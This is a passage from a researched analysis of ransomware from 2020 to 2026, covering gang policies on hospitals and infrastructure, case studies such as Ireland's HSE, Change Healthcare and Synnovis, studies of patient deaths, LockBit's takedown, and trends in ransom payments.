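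Operators have more reason to be careful, since they depend on a brand and a steady flow of ransoms. REvil's approval rule and DarkSide's promise to check victims were attempts to stop one affiliate from ruining the business for everyone else. But an operator who rejects a rich victim loses the commission and perhaps the affiliate, who may take the victim to a competitor. The new rules also left out many victims whose disruption would harm the public. REvil's list covered hospitals, schools and governments but not food or fuel, and on 1 June the gang collected $11 million from the meat processor JBS.

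### Whether attacks on infrastructure fell afterwards

There is little sign that ransomware groups retreated. Oosthoek and colleagues traced $13.5 million in payments to ransomware services in May 2021 and $12.8 million in June, two of the highest monthly totals in their data. A few very large ransoms produced those peaks, and JBS's payment alone made up most of June's total. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks, but they are hard to reconcile with a retreat.

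Not every gang showed this restraint. Conti locked the computers of Ireland's health service in the same week that DarkSide closed. Gray and colleagues report that Conti ranked among the top three gangs in both 2020 and 2021, by both victims and ransoms. In July REvil attacked a software supplier, and 800 supermarkets in Sweden closed as a result.

BlackMatter shows that the new rules could mean little in practice. Krebs on Security describes these relaunches as a chance for leaders to declare certain victims, such as critical infrastructure, off limits. BlackMatter did so, but in September 2021 it still attacked NEW Cooperative, a grain cooperative in Iowa. When the cooperative's negotiators protested that it was part of the food supply, the gang replied that its rules didn't apply to the cooperative.

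The FBI received 870 ransomware complaints from critical infrastructure organisations in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. The category includes hospitals, banks and manufacturers as well as pipelines. The FBI began counting these complaints separately only in June 2021, so its figures can't show whether attacks dipped just after the Colonial attack.

Gangs became less conspicuous in some ways, by recruiting privately and changing names when they attracted too much attention. Extortion may since have become quieter too. Google Cloud reported suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it analysed for 2025, up from 57% the year before, and theft alone needn't interrupt a victim's operations. Fear of governments may be one reason, but daily.dev's *Ransomware Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures in a Shifting Threat Landscape*, a summary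 of Google's findings, links the growth of theft-only extortion and the move to smaller victims to falling profits.

Some affiliates may now avoid fuel pipelines in particular, but this would be hard to detect. Fuel shutdowns on Colonial's scale were already extremely rare before 2021, when gangs had no special reason to avoid causing them, so even several years without another would be weak evidence of restraint.

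## Attacks on hospitals, 2020–2026

Attacks that disrupt hospitals are much more common than fuel shutdowns like Colonial's. The Health Management Academy, which works with American health systems, counted 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care since 2022. Van Alstin noted in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (2026) that hospitals did not report all of them to the federal government.

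Several of the best-known gangs had promised to leave hospitals alone. If they could already break into hospitals and were choosing not to, they had no need to save up for it, which would weaken the reinvestment explanation.

### Why hospitals are attractive victims

Hospital staff need computers to read scans, dispense drugs and monitor patients. Hospitals therefore can't go long without them, and an attacker's deadline puts more pressure on a hospital than on a law firm. An early version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, a study of American hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, estimates that an average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue during an attack, not counting payments to investigators or lawyers.

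Medical records also make the threat to publish stolen files unusually effective. In an attack on Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States, the BlackCat gang stole photographs of breast cancer patients, naked from the waist up, and posted them on the dark web (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*).

Hospitals are also often easy to break into. According to McGlave and colleagues, many employees exchange email without watching for phishing, and old software may go unpatched. The pandemic made break-ins easier, because staff were overworked and hospitals hastily installed systems for remote appointments.

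Between 2016 and 2021, ransomware struck 163 of 4,531 general hospitals in the United States, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. The victims had an average revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for the rest. Attackers may have preferred hospitals that could pay, or bigger hospitals may have had more employees to trick and more devices to exploit.

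Ransomware gangs also have reasons to avoid hospitals. Many public hospitals can't or won't pay, and an attack that endangers patients makes it harder for a government to ignore the gang. A gang that promises to spare hospitals therefore gives up little income and might keep the police away.

### The promises and how they failed

In March 2020, the news site BleepingComputer asked ransomware gangs whether they would keep attacking hospitals. Maze said it would stop attacking medical organisations until the pandemic stabilised. A few days earlier, it had stolen files from Hammersmith Medicines Research, a London company that runs drug and vaccine trials, and it published some of them after making the promise.

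The ransomware gang DoppelPaymer said it tried to avoid hospitals and would unlock one for free if it hit one by mistake. In September 2020, attackers using its software locked the computers of Düsseldorf's university hospital. Their ransom note was addressed to the university, and when police told them they had hit a hospital, they handed over the decryption key. By then the hospital was turning ambulances away. One woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city, and news reports blamed the delay. Prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway and dropped their homicide investigation.

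DoppelPaymer's attackers largely kept their promise in Düsseldorf, but that didn't protect the patients. A gang that breaks into any network it can may not know whose computers it has locked until someone tells it.

The gang behind TrickBot, Ryuk and Conti is harder to excuse. McGlave and colleagues point to documents, obtained by journalists and police, that show the gang deliberately targeting healthcare during the pandemic. In October 2020 US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of Ryuk attacks, and in May 2021 Conti shut down much of Ireland's health service. At least some of the staff believed there was a ban on healthcare targets, because a developer cites one in Conti's leaked chats.

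In December 2023 the FBI seized some of BlackCat's websites and gave victims a tool to unlock their files. BlackCat's operator responded by publicly lifting the gang's restriction and allowing affiliates to attack hospitals. US agencies reported that by late February, healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the gang had named since mid-December.

The rule change took effect within weeks at no expense to BlackCat, which suggests its affiliates already had the skills and access they needed. The evidence is imperfect because leak sites mostly name victims who haven't paid, and because BlackCat had attacked hospitals before the change, including Lehigh Valley's. Still, the gang became more dangerous to patients just after the police had cost it money.

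### Ireland's Health Service Executive, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health system. In March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email, and the attackers spent eight weeks inside the network. On 12 May Beaumont Hospital in Dublin noticed malicious activity and alerted the HSE, according to the timeline in the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The attackers were still browsing folders and opening files that day and the next. They ran Conti's ransomware early on 14 May.

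The HSE had more than 70,000 devices at 4,000 locations, and the attack affected over 80% of its systems. Thirty-one of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy, according to The Stack's account of an independent review by the consultancy PwC. The reviewers found that nobody at senior level was responsible for cybersecurity and that the HSE had no plan for recovering from a ransomware attack on this scale.

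Conti demanded about $20 million, and the Irish government refused to pay. Six days after the attack, the gang handed over the decryption key for free but still threatened to sell or publish the stolen data. It isn't clear why it gave up the key. The attack came a week after the one on Colonial, when every large gang had reason to fear governments, and Ireland was unlikely to change its mind after publicly refusing to pay.

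Even with the decryption key, recovery took four months. According to the Irish Post's *Independent report finds there was no one responsible for cybersecurity in HSE*, the HSE's contractor confirmed on 21 May that the key worked. Staff then had to decrypt systems, clean workstations and restore applications one by one. By 21 September they had recovered all the servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. The HSE estimated that it had spent about €80 million on responding to the attack by late 2022.

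The attack harmed patients during those months. Straw and colleagues cite a report on five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted, which can give a tumour time to regrow.

Conti was rich by then and had dozens of people on its payroll, but this attack required little of its money or staff. The PwC review listed the attack's simplicity among the factors that limited the damage. A more patient gang, or one that withheld the decryption key, could have done much more harm.

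### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, carries claims and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. It handles about 15 billion transactions a year. On 12 February 2024 a BlackCat affiliate logged in to one of its remote-access portals with a stolen password. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, the same weakness that let attackers into Colonial. Nine days later the affiliate locked systems at Change, and the company disconnected the others to contain the damage.

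The attack cut off much of hospitals' income, although it didn't lock any of their own computers. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and doctors couldn't submit claims. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. UnitedHealth lent healthcare providers about $9 billion to keep them operating.

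Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that he had decided to pay the ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. A few days after the payment, someone using the name "Notchy" said on a criminal forum that he had carried out the attack and that BlackCat's operators had kept all the money. He said he still had four terabytes of stolen data. The operators then put up a fake police seizure notice and closed the service.

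UnitedHealth had paid the operators not to release the files, but the person who held them had received none of the money. In April another gang, RansomHub, claimed to have the data and demanded a second payment. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the attack had exposed the information of about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

BlackCat's operators had just collected one of the largest ransoms on record, and they used the money to quit. They may have resurfaced under another name, but publicly cheating a successful affiliate would be odd if they planned to reinvest in ransomware.

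### Synnovis, 2024

On 3 June 2024, the Qilin gang locked the systems of Synnovis, which runs blood-testing laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

Hospitals couldn't match patients' blood types as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most recipients. This caused a shortage, and the health service appealed for donors nationwide. Synnovis didn't pay the ransom, and Qilin published the stolen data.

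Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital announced the death in June 2025. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. This is stronger evidence that an attack contributed to a death than there was in the Düsseldorf case, though it doesn't show that the patient would otherwise have lived.

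Qilin told the BBC that it was sorry for those who had suffered but that it had attacked the laboratories on purpose, in retaliation for British actions in an unnamed war. It may have invented this political motive, since a gang that wants money has good reason to do so after a public outcry.

As with Colonial, the harm from the attacks on Change and Synnovis was so large because many other organisations depended on a single supplier.

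### Deaths among patients in attacked hospitals

A single death is hard to attribute to an attack, because many hospital patients are already very ill. In the published version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) instead looked for a rise in deaths across many attacks. They used a database they had built of 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021, 74 of which affected hospitals. They linked the attacks to records from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

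The researchers focused on patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared them with patients who had been admitted in the previous five weeks and had left before the attack. Comparing everyone treated before and during an attack would be misleading, since a hospital under attack sends many emergency patients elsewhere.

Those two groups differ even without an attack, because people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. So the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals that escaped the attack, and subtracted it:

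Effect = (deaths among patients present on the day − deaths among earlier patients, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at comparison hospitals)

Each term is a death rate, adjusted for factors such as age, chronic illness and intensive care. The main comparison group was similar hospitals in the same state but a different hospital region, so they weren't receiving patients diverted from the attacked hospital. A second comparison used hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

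| Version and comparison group | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, other hospitals in the state | 0.77 | −0.1 to 1.6 |
| Published version, matched hospitals | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Published version, hospitals attacked later | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Matched hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 1.15 | 0.0 to 2.3 |
| Hospitals attacked later, without the two largest attacks | 1.26 | 0.1 to 2.4 |

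Normally just under 4% of these patients died in hospital, so the published estimates amount to a 34–38% increase in the death rate. That is about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients already in hospital when the attack began.

The main estimate rose from 0.77 in the earlier version to 1.27 in the published one. The published version narrowed the comparison group to hospitals that resembled the attacked ones, which probably explains much of the change. When the comparison group was hospitals attacked later, the estimate hardly changed from the earlier version's 1.2. The result barely depends on the adjustments for patients' age and health, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues.

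In the earlier version, the increase in deaths was larger in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, as expected if the disruption was killing people. Those attacks led to 1.28 to 1.87 extra deaths per 100 patients. Among Black patients, the increase across all the attacks was about 2.2 per 100.

The earlier version found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which doesn't fit so well with the rise in hospital deaths. The attacks may have hastened deaths that were only weeks away. They may also have kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice, which would raise the hospital's death rate without adding any deaths. Straw and colleagues quote a clinician who needed six hours during an outage to move a patient to comfort care. The effect could also be real but hard to detect after discharge, because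 many elderly patients die in that period anyway.

News coverage of the research has focused on the total number of deaths. SecureWorld (2024) gave an early estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Straw and colleagues give a later estimate of 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month.

The later range of 69 to 76 deaths understates the uncertainty. Dividing 69 by 1.27%, or 76 by 1.40%, gives about 5,400 patients, so the two ends of the range seem to come from the two comparison groups. Allowing for statistical error, the total could be anywhere from about 20 to 120. The estimate also leaves out patients without this insurance, people who arrived after the attack began, and people whose ambulance went to another hospital.

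An attack that ends quickly may do less harm. The WannaCry attack, which hit many British hospitals in 2017, lasted less than 24 hours. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals but no difference in deaths.

Hospitals' own reports won't settle how much harm ransomware attacks cause. In Reddit posts that Straw and colleagues collected, some staff wrote that fear of losing their jobs had kept them from reporting problems. *Something to Talk About* (2026) matched 309 Facebook posts and 1,319 Reddit posts to known attacks on hospitals. The posts describe pharmacy problems, diverted patients and mental health problems among staff. Such posts help show how an attack hurts people, but they can't be used to measure how often that happens.

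### Neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital turns ambulances away, nearby hospitals have to take the patients. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a system of four hospitals in San Diego County that treated a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two nearby emergency departments that weren't attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%, and the median wait for a treatment area went from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left before anyone saw them rose from 158 to 360.

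Confirmed strokes at these departments also more than doubled, from 22 to 47. Despite the strain, staff didn't take longer to scan or treat stroke patients.

In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) studied patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached the same two hospitals. In the four weeks before the attack, 4 out of 10 survived with good brain function. During the attack only 1 out of 22 did, and afterwards 5 out of 12. Longer ambulance journeys could explain this, but the researchers lacked complete data on journey times and on whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation. The drop from 40% to 4.5% is concerning, but with so few patients it is a poor estimate of the usual effect.

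A wider study also found crowding outside San Diego. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, examined eight attacks that disrupted 15 Californian hospitals. Nearby hospitals had busier emergency departments for up to four weeks, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2024), but their inpatient admissions did not change significantly.

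Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. They estimated 0.13 extra deaths per 100 patients across the surrounding region, with a standard error of 0.15. This is consistent with the San Diego findings, because someone already admitted is much less exposed to the disruption than someone in an ambulance looking for an open emergency department.

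### Hospital incidents in late 2026

On the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026, the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on a Caribbean island of about 380,000 people, lost the use of its computers and telephones. It suspended radiotherapy, cancelled a day of chemotherapy and postponed operations, but continued emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reported that the attack had encrypted the hospital's databases.

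France's cybersecurity agency said the incident appeared to involve ransomware. It was investigating whether the attackers had come in through a technology supplier that had reportedly been hacked months earlier. The hospital said it had received no ransom demand and would not pay one. As of 25 November, nobody had publicly identified the attackers.

Less is known about Monadnock Community Hospital, which has 25 beds in Peterborough, New Hampshire. Because of a server outage, it began diverting ambulances on Monday 9 November and cancelled major planned operations. While reporting *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, Topping (2026) asked the hospital twice whether the outage was cyber-related, and it did not say. The diversion brought more patients to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, which asked ambulance crews to use hospitals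 in Manchester or Concord when they could. In early December, *THE HOSPITAL IS OPEN. THE COMPUTERS AREN’T* (Hicks, 2026) described ambulance diversions in southern New Hampshire that had lasted nearly a month, probably because of the same outage. Monadnock should not count as a ransomware case unless someone confirms that ransomware caused the outage.

Two other small American hospitals had similar disruptions that autumn. In Missouri, the Wallstreet gang claimed an attack on Cedar County Memorial Hospital after an outage disrupted records, scans and emergency care. The hospital had not confirmed ransomware or data theft, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). In Nebraska, a cyberattack forced Community Medical Center in Falls City to send critical patients elsewhere and replace its computers and network. DysruptionHub's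 *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) calls the incident a cyberattack rather than ransomware.

When a small, remote hospital closes its doors, the harm can be great even though it has few patients. An earlier study by Neprash's team, cited by Straw and colleagues, found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural victims than for urban ones. A gang that has saved up for bigger targets is also unlikely to attack a 25-bed hospital.

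### Whether reaching hospitals took money

Attackers were already breaking into hospitals when ransomware was still a small business. Hollywood Presbyterian, one of SamSam's alleged victims, paid only $17,000 in 2016, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. Later, richer gangs used methods that those earlier attackers could have afforded. Conti got into the Irish health service through an email attachment, and BlackCat's affiliate got into Change Healthcare with a stolen password.

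Ransom money may still have increased the number of attacks. Attacks on American healthcare providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, and a gang that can pay staff can work on many networks at once. Ransoms also funded the operators' services, which gave affiliates the software to attack hospitals. Reinvested ransoms could therefore explain part of the rise, though newcomers copying a proven method would have the same effect.

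Greater technical capability poorly explains why gangs attacked hospitals in the first place. If they had lacked the means, they would have had no reason to ban such attacks, and BlackCat's affiliates could not have turned to healthcare so soon after their operator lifted its ban. Attackers held back mostly because of fear of the consequences, an operator's rules or, in a few cases, perhaps conscience. DoppelPaymer's attackers gave up a ransom in Düsseldorf when they learned that the victim was a hospital. A little over three years later, BlackCat's operator told affiliates to go ahead with attacks on hospitals.

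## LockBit's takedown and the market since, 2024–2026

Two months after the FBI seized some of BlackCat's websites, British and American police took over LockBit, which Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) called the world's most harmful cybercrime group. LockBit had collected ransoms for four years, so it had plenty of money to reinvest. The police also obtained its internal records, which show how many of its affiliates earned anything.

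### LockBit's affiliates and income

LockBit was a ransomware service whose affiliates paid thousands to join and gave it 20% of each ransom. In return, according to DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down*, they got custom-built encryption software, use of its leak site and sometimes help with negotiations.

Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates used LockBit to build more than 7,000 attacks, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The attacks targeted over 100 hospitals and healthcare companies, and at least 2,110 victims negotiated to some extent.

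Most LockBit affiliates seem to have earned nothing. Of the 194 whom investigators identified, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently received no ransom. These 114 had the same software and leak site as the 80 who were paid, so they probably lacked skill or persistence, though some may have joined too late to collect.

Estimates of LockBit's income vary as widely as CryptoLocker's. The US State Department put ransoms at over $144 million, while FinCEN counted $252.4 million in bank reports for 2022 to 2024. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) gives more than $500 million for 2020 to 2024.

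A surprising amount of LockBit's money was unspent. Cybersixgill's *Operation Cronos v LockBit* reports that the NCA found over 500 LockBit-related addresses, which had received more than $125 million since July 2022 and still held 2,200 bitcoins, worth about $110 million. That valuation assumes $50,000 a coin, and bitcoin traded far below that for most of the period, so the unspent share was smaller than it looks. But even at half the price, the coins would amount to more than two-fifths of what came in. Some of the addresses may have belonged to affiliates, and the owners may have planned to spend the money on attacks later, but they had not yet reinvested it.

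### Operation Cronos

On 20 February 2024, the National Crime Agency (NCA) revealed that it had infiltrated LockBit's network. Working with the FBI and partners from nine other countries, it took control of LockBit's leak site, its source code and the system affiliates used to build their attacks. The task force also took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* says the agency had obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys, a number that later grew to 2,500.

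Seizing servers had only slowed earlier criminal networks, such as Emotet. This time the police also tried to ruin LockBit's reputation among criminals by exposing its affiliates on its own leak site. *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024) reports that by October the NCA was saying that it held every affiliate's username, all the negotiations and a record of which affiliate had attacked which victim.

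The seized systems still contained data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it. Affiliates hadn't known that LockBit was keeping the data when they promised victims it would be deleted.

The operator, known as LockBitSupp, had misled the public about hospitals too. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, he apologised, gave the hospital a free decryption tool and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

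LockBitSupp had once offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his identity. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

### LockBit's attempts to return

After the takedown, LockBit reopened its leak site with a padded list of victims. By May 2024 it had 69 active affiliates, and its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The NCA judged the remaining affiliates less skilled. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, ranked LockBit first among ransomware groups in its 2024 review and 35th in its 2025 review.

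The gang tried again in September 2025 with a new version, LockBit 5.0. VPNCentral's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock* reports that it had recovered to fourth place in the first quarter of 2026, with 163 claimed victims. But LockBit claimed fewer victims in each following quarter and had dropped out of the top ten by the third, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Researchers suggest that its former affiliates had found new partners and saw no reason to return.

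Operation Cronos badly damaged LockBit's service, but many of the affiliates who had broken into networks for it carried on elsewhere. Talos thinks the gangs Akira and Play probably owe part of their success to affiliates they absorbed from defunct groups such as LockBit.

LockBit's failure to recover suggests that money alone doesn't make a gang dangerous. Its operator still had his freedom, years of experience, and presumably some of his savings, although the frozen accounts must have reduced them. He could pay programmers for a new version, but he couldn't easily regain the trust of affiliates whose names he had let the police obtain.

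### What victims paid from 2020 to 2025

Ransomware income had grown quickly before the takedown. In Senate testimony, Koven (2022) put the average payment at $25,000 in 2019, $88,000 in 2020 and more than $121,000 in 2021. Chainalysis, Koven's employer, has since revised its annual totals several times, and every first count in the table below was too low.

| Year | First annual count | Later count |
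|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $694 million by May 2022, since revised to more than 2025's $820 million |
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | About $1.23 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | May pass $900 million |

Schneier, in *Ransomware Payments Are Down*, quotes the early figures for 2021 and 2022, and ASIS International gives the later ones.

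Chainalysis's upward revisions have been getting smaller. Within a year of first publishing each total, it raised the figure by 27% for 2021, 24% for 2022, about 14% for 2023 and 10% for 2024. Another 10% revision would lift the 2025 total slightly above 2024's, so it is safer to call the two years level than to say payments fell.

Another tracing company, TRM Labs, estimated that ransom payments totaled about $850 million in 2025, roughly the same as the year before, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

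Payments still fell from 2023 to 2024, by about 27% on the current figures. Bank reports, a separate source, also show a drop, of a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million, although the number of incidents barely changed (1,512 and then 1,476). The median payment in those reports fell by only 11%, so a large part of the decline must have come from very large ransoms.

FinCEN links the fall to the police actions against BlackCat and LockBit. The two gangs together accounted for about 31% of the payments in its reports from 2022 to 2024, so losing both could plausibly have had an effect this large. The timing also fits. *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025) gives Chainalysis's first figures as $492 million for the first half of 2024 and $321 million for the second. Early counts tend to miss the most recent payments, but even if all of the later $79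 million upward revision belonged to the second half, that half's total would still be nearly a fifth below the first's.

Ransomware groups received far fewer large payments in 2024, and Operation Cronos, the police action against LockBit, is one of the most likely causes. It doesn't explain the whole drop, because BlackCat's operators closed their own service after keeping the Change Healthcare ransom.

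### More attacks by more gangs

While income levelled off, the number of claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, according to the monitoring service eCrime.ch, and kept rising. The security company Check Point counted an average of 535 a month in mid-2025 (Check Point Research, *The State of Ransomware*, 2025) and about 943 a month in the third quarter of 2026, for a quarterly total of 2,830. According to Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), two other firms also recorded their highest quarter ever: GuidePoint Security, with 2,760 victims, 75% more than a year earlier, and Comparitech, with 2,627.

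These counts all rely on the gangs' own claims, which are unreliable. One gang, DeadLock, posted most of its victims for that quarter in a single batch, apparently from older attacks. But a 75% rise would require an enormous amount of padding, and three separate counts agree on the record.

The market's concentration has gone up and down, so it is hard to say that police broke it into small pieces. The ten most active groups had 71% of claimed victims in early 2025 and 56% that autumn. The top ten's share was back at 71% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), and fell to 49% in the third. By then 117 names were claiming victims, 42 of them for the first time.

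Starting a ransomware gang evidently requires few resources. Spanish and German police dismantled one called KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. Many new names probably belong to experienced criminals, but cheap software, cheap network access and copied methods explain this influx better than accumulated profits do.

Many attackers have turned to smaller firms. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that there were fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because gangs assume "smaller victims pay faster". Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized firms and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. Akira took the high-volume approach, demanding less than other gangs but getting paid more often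 than average.

The median payment in Chainalysis's data more than quadrupled in 2025, which could suggest the opposite. The Record attributed the rise to gangs concentrating on larger victims. Koven said in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* that a few unusually high payments were more likely the cause. Neither explanation is convincing, because Camichel sees gangs turning to smaller companies, and a few huge ransoms hardly move a median. The simplest explanation is that many people who used to pay very small ransoms stopped paying.

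Coveware's cases also suggest that gangs still attack big companies when they can get in, though most victims are mid-sized. In the second quarter of 2026, companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of its cases, up from the first quarter, and the median victim had 750 employees. GuidePoint expects more attacks on small organisations, because AI agents now do parts of the work that once made small victims not worth a criminal's time.

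### Coveware's figures for 2026

The average and median ransom payments moved in opposite directions twice in Coveware's 2026 figures. In the second quarter, the average payment among its clients nearly tripled to $1,880,612, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* attributes the high average to a handful of very large payments, many from law firms. The Silent Ransom Group had stolen the firms' client files by phoning staff and pretending to be technical support. In some cases its people walked into the offices and asked to use a computer. The share of Coveware's clients who paid fell to a record low, and only 15% paid when the attackers had stolen data without locking any files.

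In the third quarter, the average payment fell to $1,025,278 and the median rose to $400,000, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Slightly more clients paid, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without a ransom. With so few clients paying, a handful of cases can change either figure a lot, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

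### Why the payment rates disagree

Chainalysis and Coveware both report that fewer victims pay, but their payment rates measure different things. For 2024, Chainalysis gives 63.8%, as reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, while Coveware had 28% early that year. Their 2025 figures happened to be close, with Chainalysis at 28% and Coveware at 23% for the third quarter, according to Paganini (2025), in *Ransomware payments hit record low*.

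Coveware, a specialist firm, bases its payment rate on how many of its own clients paid, so the rate doesn't depend on what gangs claim. Those clients are mostly mid-sized or large organisations, and they may have better advice than the average victim.

Chainalysis's payment rate appears to divide the number of payments traced on the ledger by the number of victims gangs claim. Gangs often omit or remove victims who pay, so some victims counted in the numerator may be missing from the denominator. False claims lower the rate, as do untraced payments, especially for the latest year. If the rate is calculated this way, the number of payments fell by about a third in 2025 while their total value hardly changed.

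Other surveys use still other groups of victims:

| Source of the rate | Share who paid | Who counts as a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 64% in 2024, 29% in 2025 | Apparently, victims whom gangs claimed |
| Coveware | 28% in early 2024, just over 20% in late 2026 | Its own clients |
| GuidePoint | 50% in the third quarter of 2025, 21% a year later | Its own negotiations (18, then 29) |
| Verizon | 31% in its 2026 report | Ransomware victims in breaches it examined |
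| Sophos | 48% in its 2026 report | Survey respondents whose files attackers had locked |

The GuidePoint figures come from *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026), and the Verizon figure comes from *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026).

The 48% payment rate in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is close to the survey's average for the past four years, while rates elsewhere have fallen. But attackers locked files in only 56% of the incidents it covered. If 48% of those victims paid, they made up about 27% of all victims in the survey, which is near the other recent figures. (Some of the rest may have paid to keep stolen data private.) So part of the fall elsewhere may come from gangs switching to data theft, where victims are much more willing to refuse, while victims with locked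 files still pay about half the time.

### Jaguar Land Rover and harm without revenue

In late August 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in several countries. Chainalysis cites an estimate of £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic damage, which made the attack the costliest cyber incident in British history. That is three times the total payments Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs worldwide that year.

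Other attacks in 2025 also did damage far out of proportion to any ransom. The retailer Marks & Spencer suffered long outages and lost hundreds of millions of pounds in market value. The Record reported that an attack on one of Whole Foods' largest suppliers left shelves in some stores empty for days.

Harm can therefore grow while the gangs' income stays flat. Sophos found the same pattern in ordinary cases, where the average cost of recovery rose 11% to $1.7 million while the median ransom fell from $1 million to $769,000.

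### Why fewer victims pay

Police action probably explains much of the fall in ransomware income in 2024, but it can't be the main reason that a smaller share of victims now pay. By late 2025 that share had been falling for six years in Coveware's data, so the decline began well before Operation Cronos.

Chainalysis and the response firm Arete give some of the credit to better backups and faster incident response. The evidence for backups is mixed. In Sophos' survey, 66% of victims with locked files restored them from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year, yet the share who paid didn't fall below its usual level. At least 14% must have both used backups and paid. Some of them probably paid to keep stolen data from being published, or paid before they knew whether their backups worked, as Colonial did.

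The evidence for distrusting the gangs is stronger. Advisers used to recommend paying LockBit because they thought it had a financial interest in keeping its word, and the seized data proved them wrong. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept samples. Then leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group named several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

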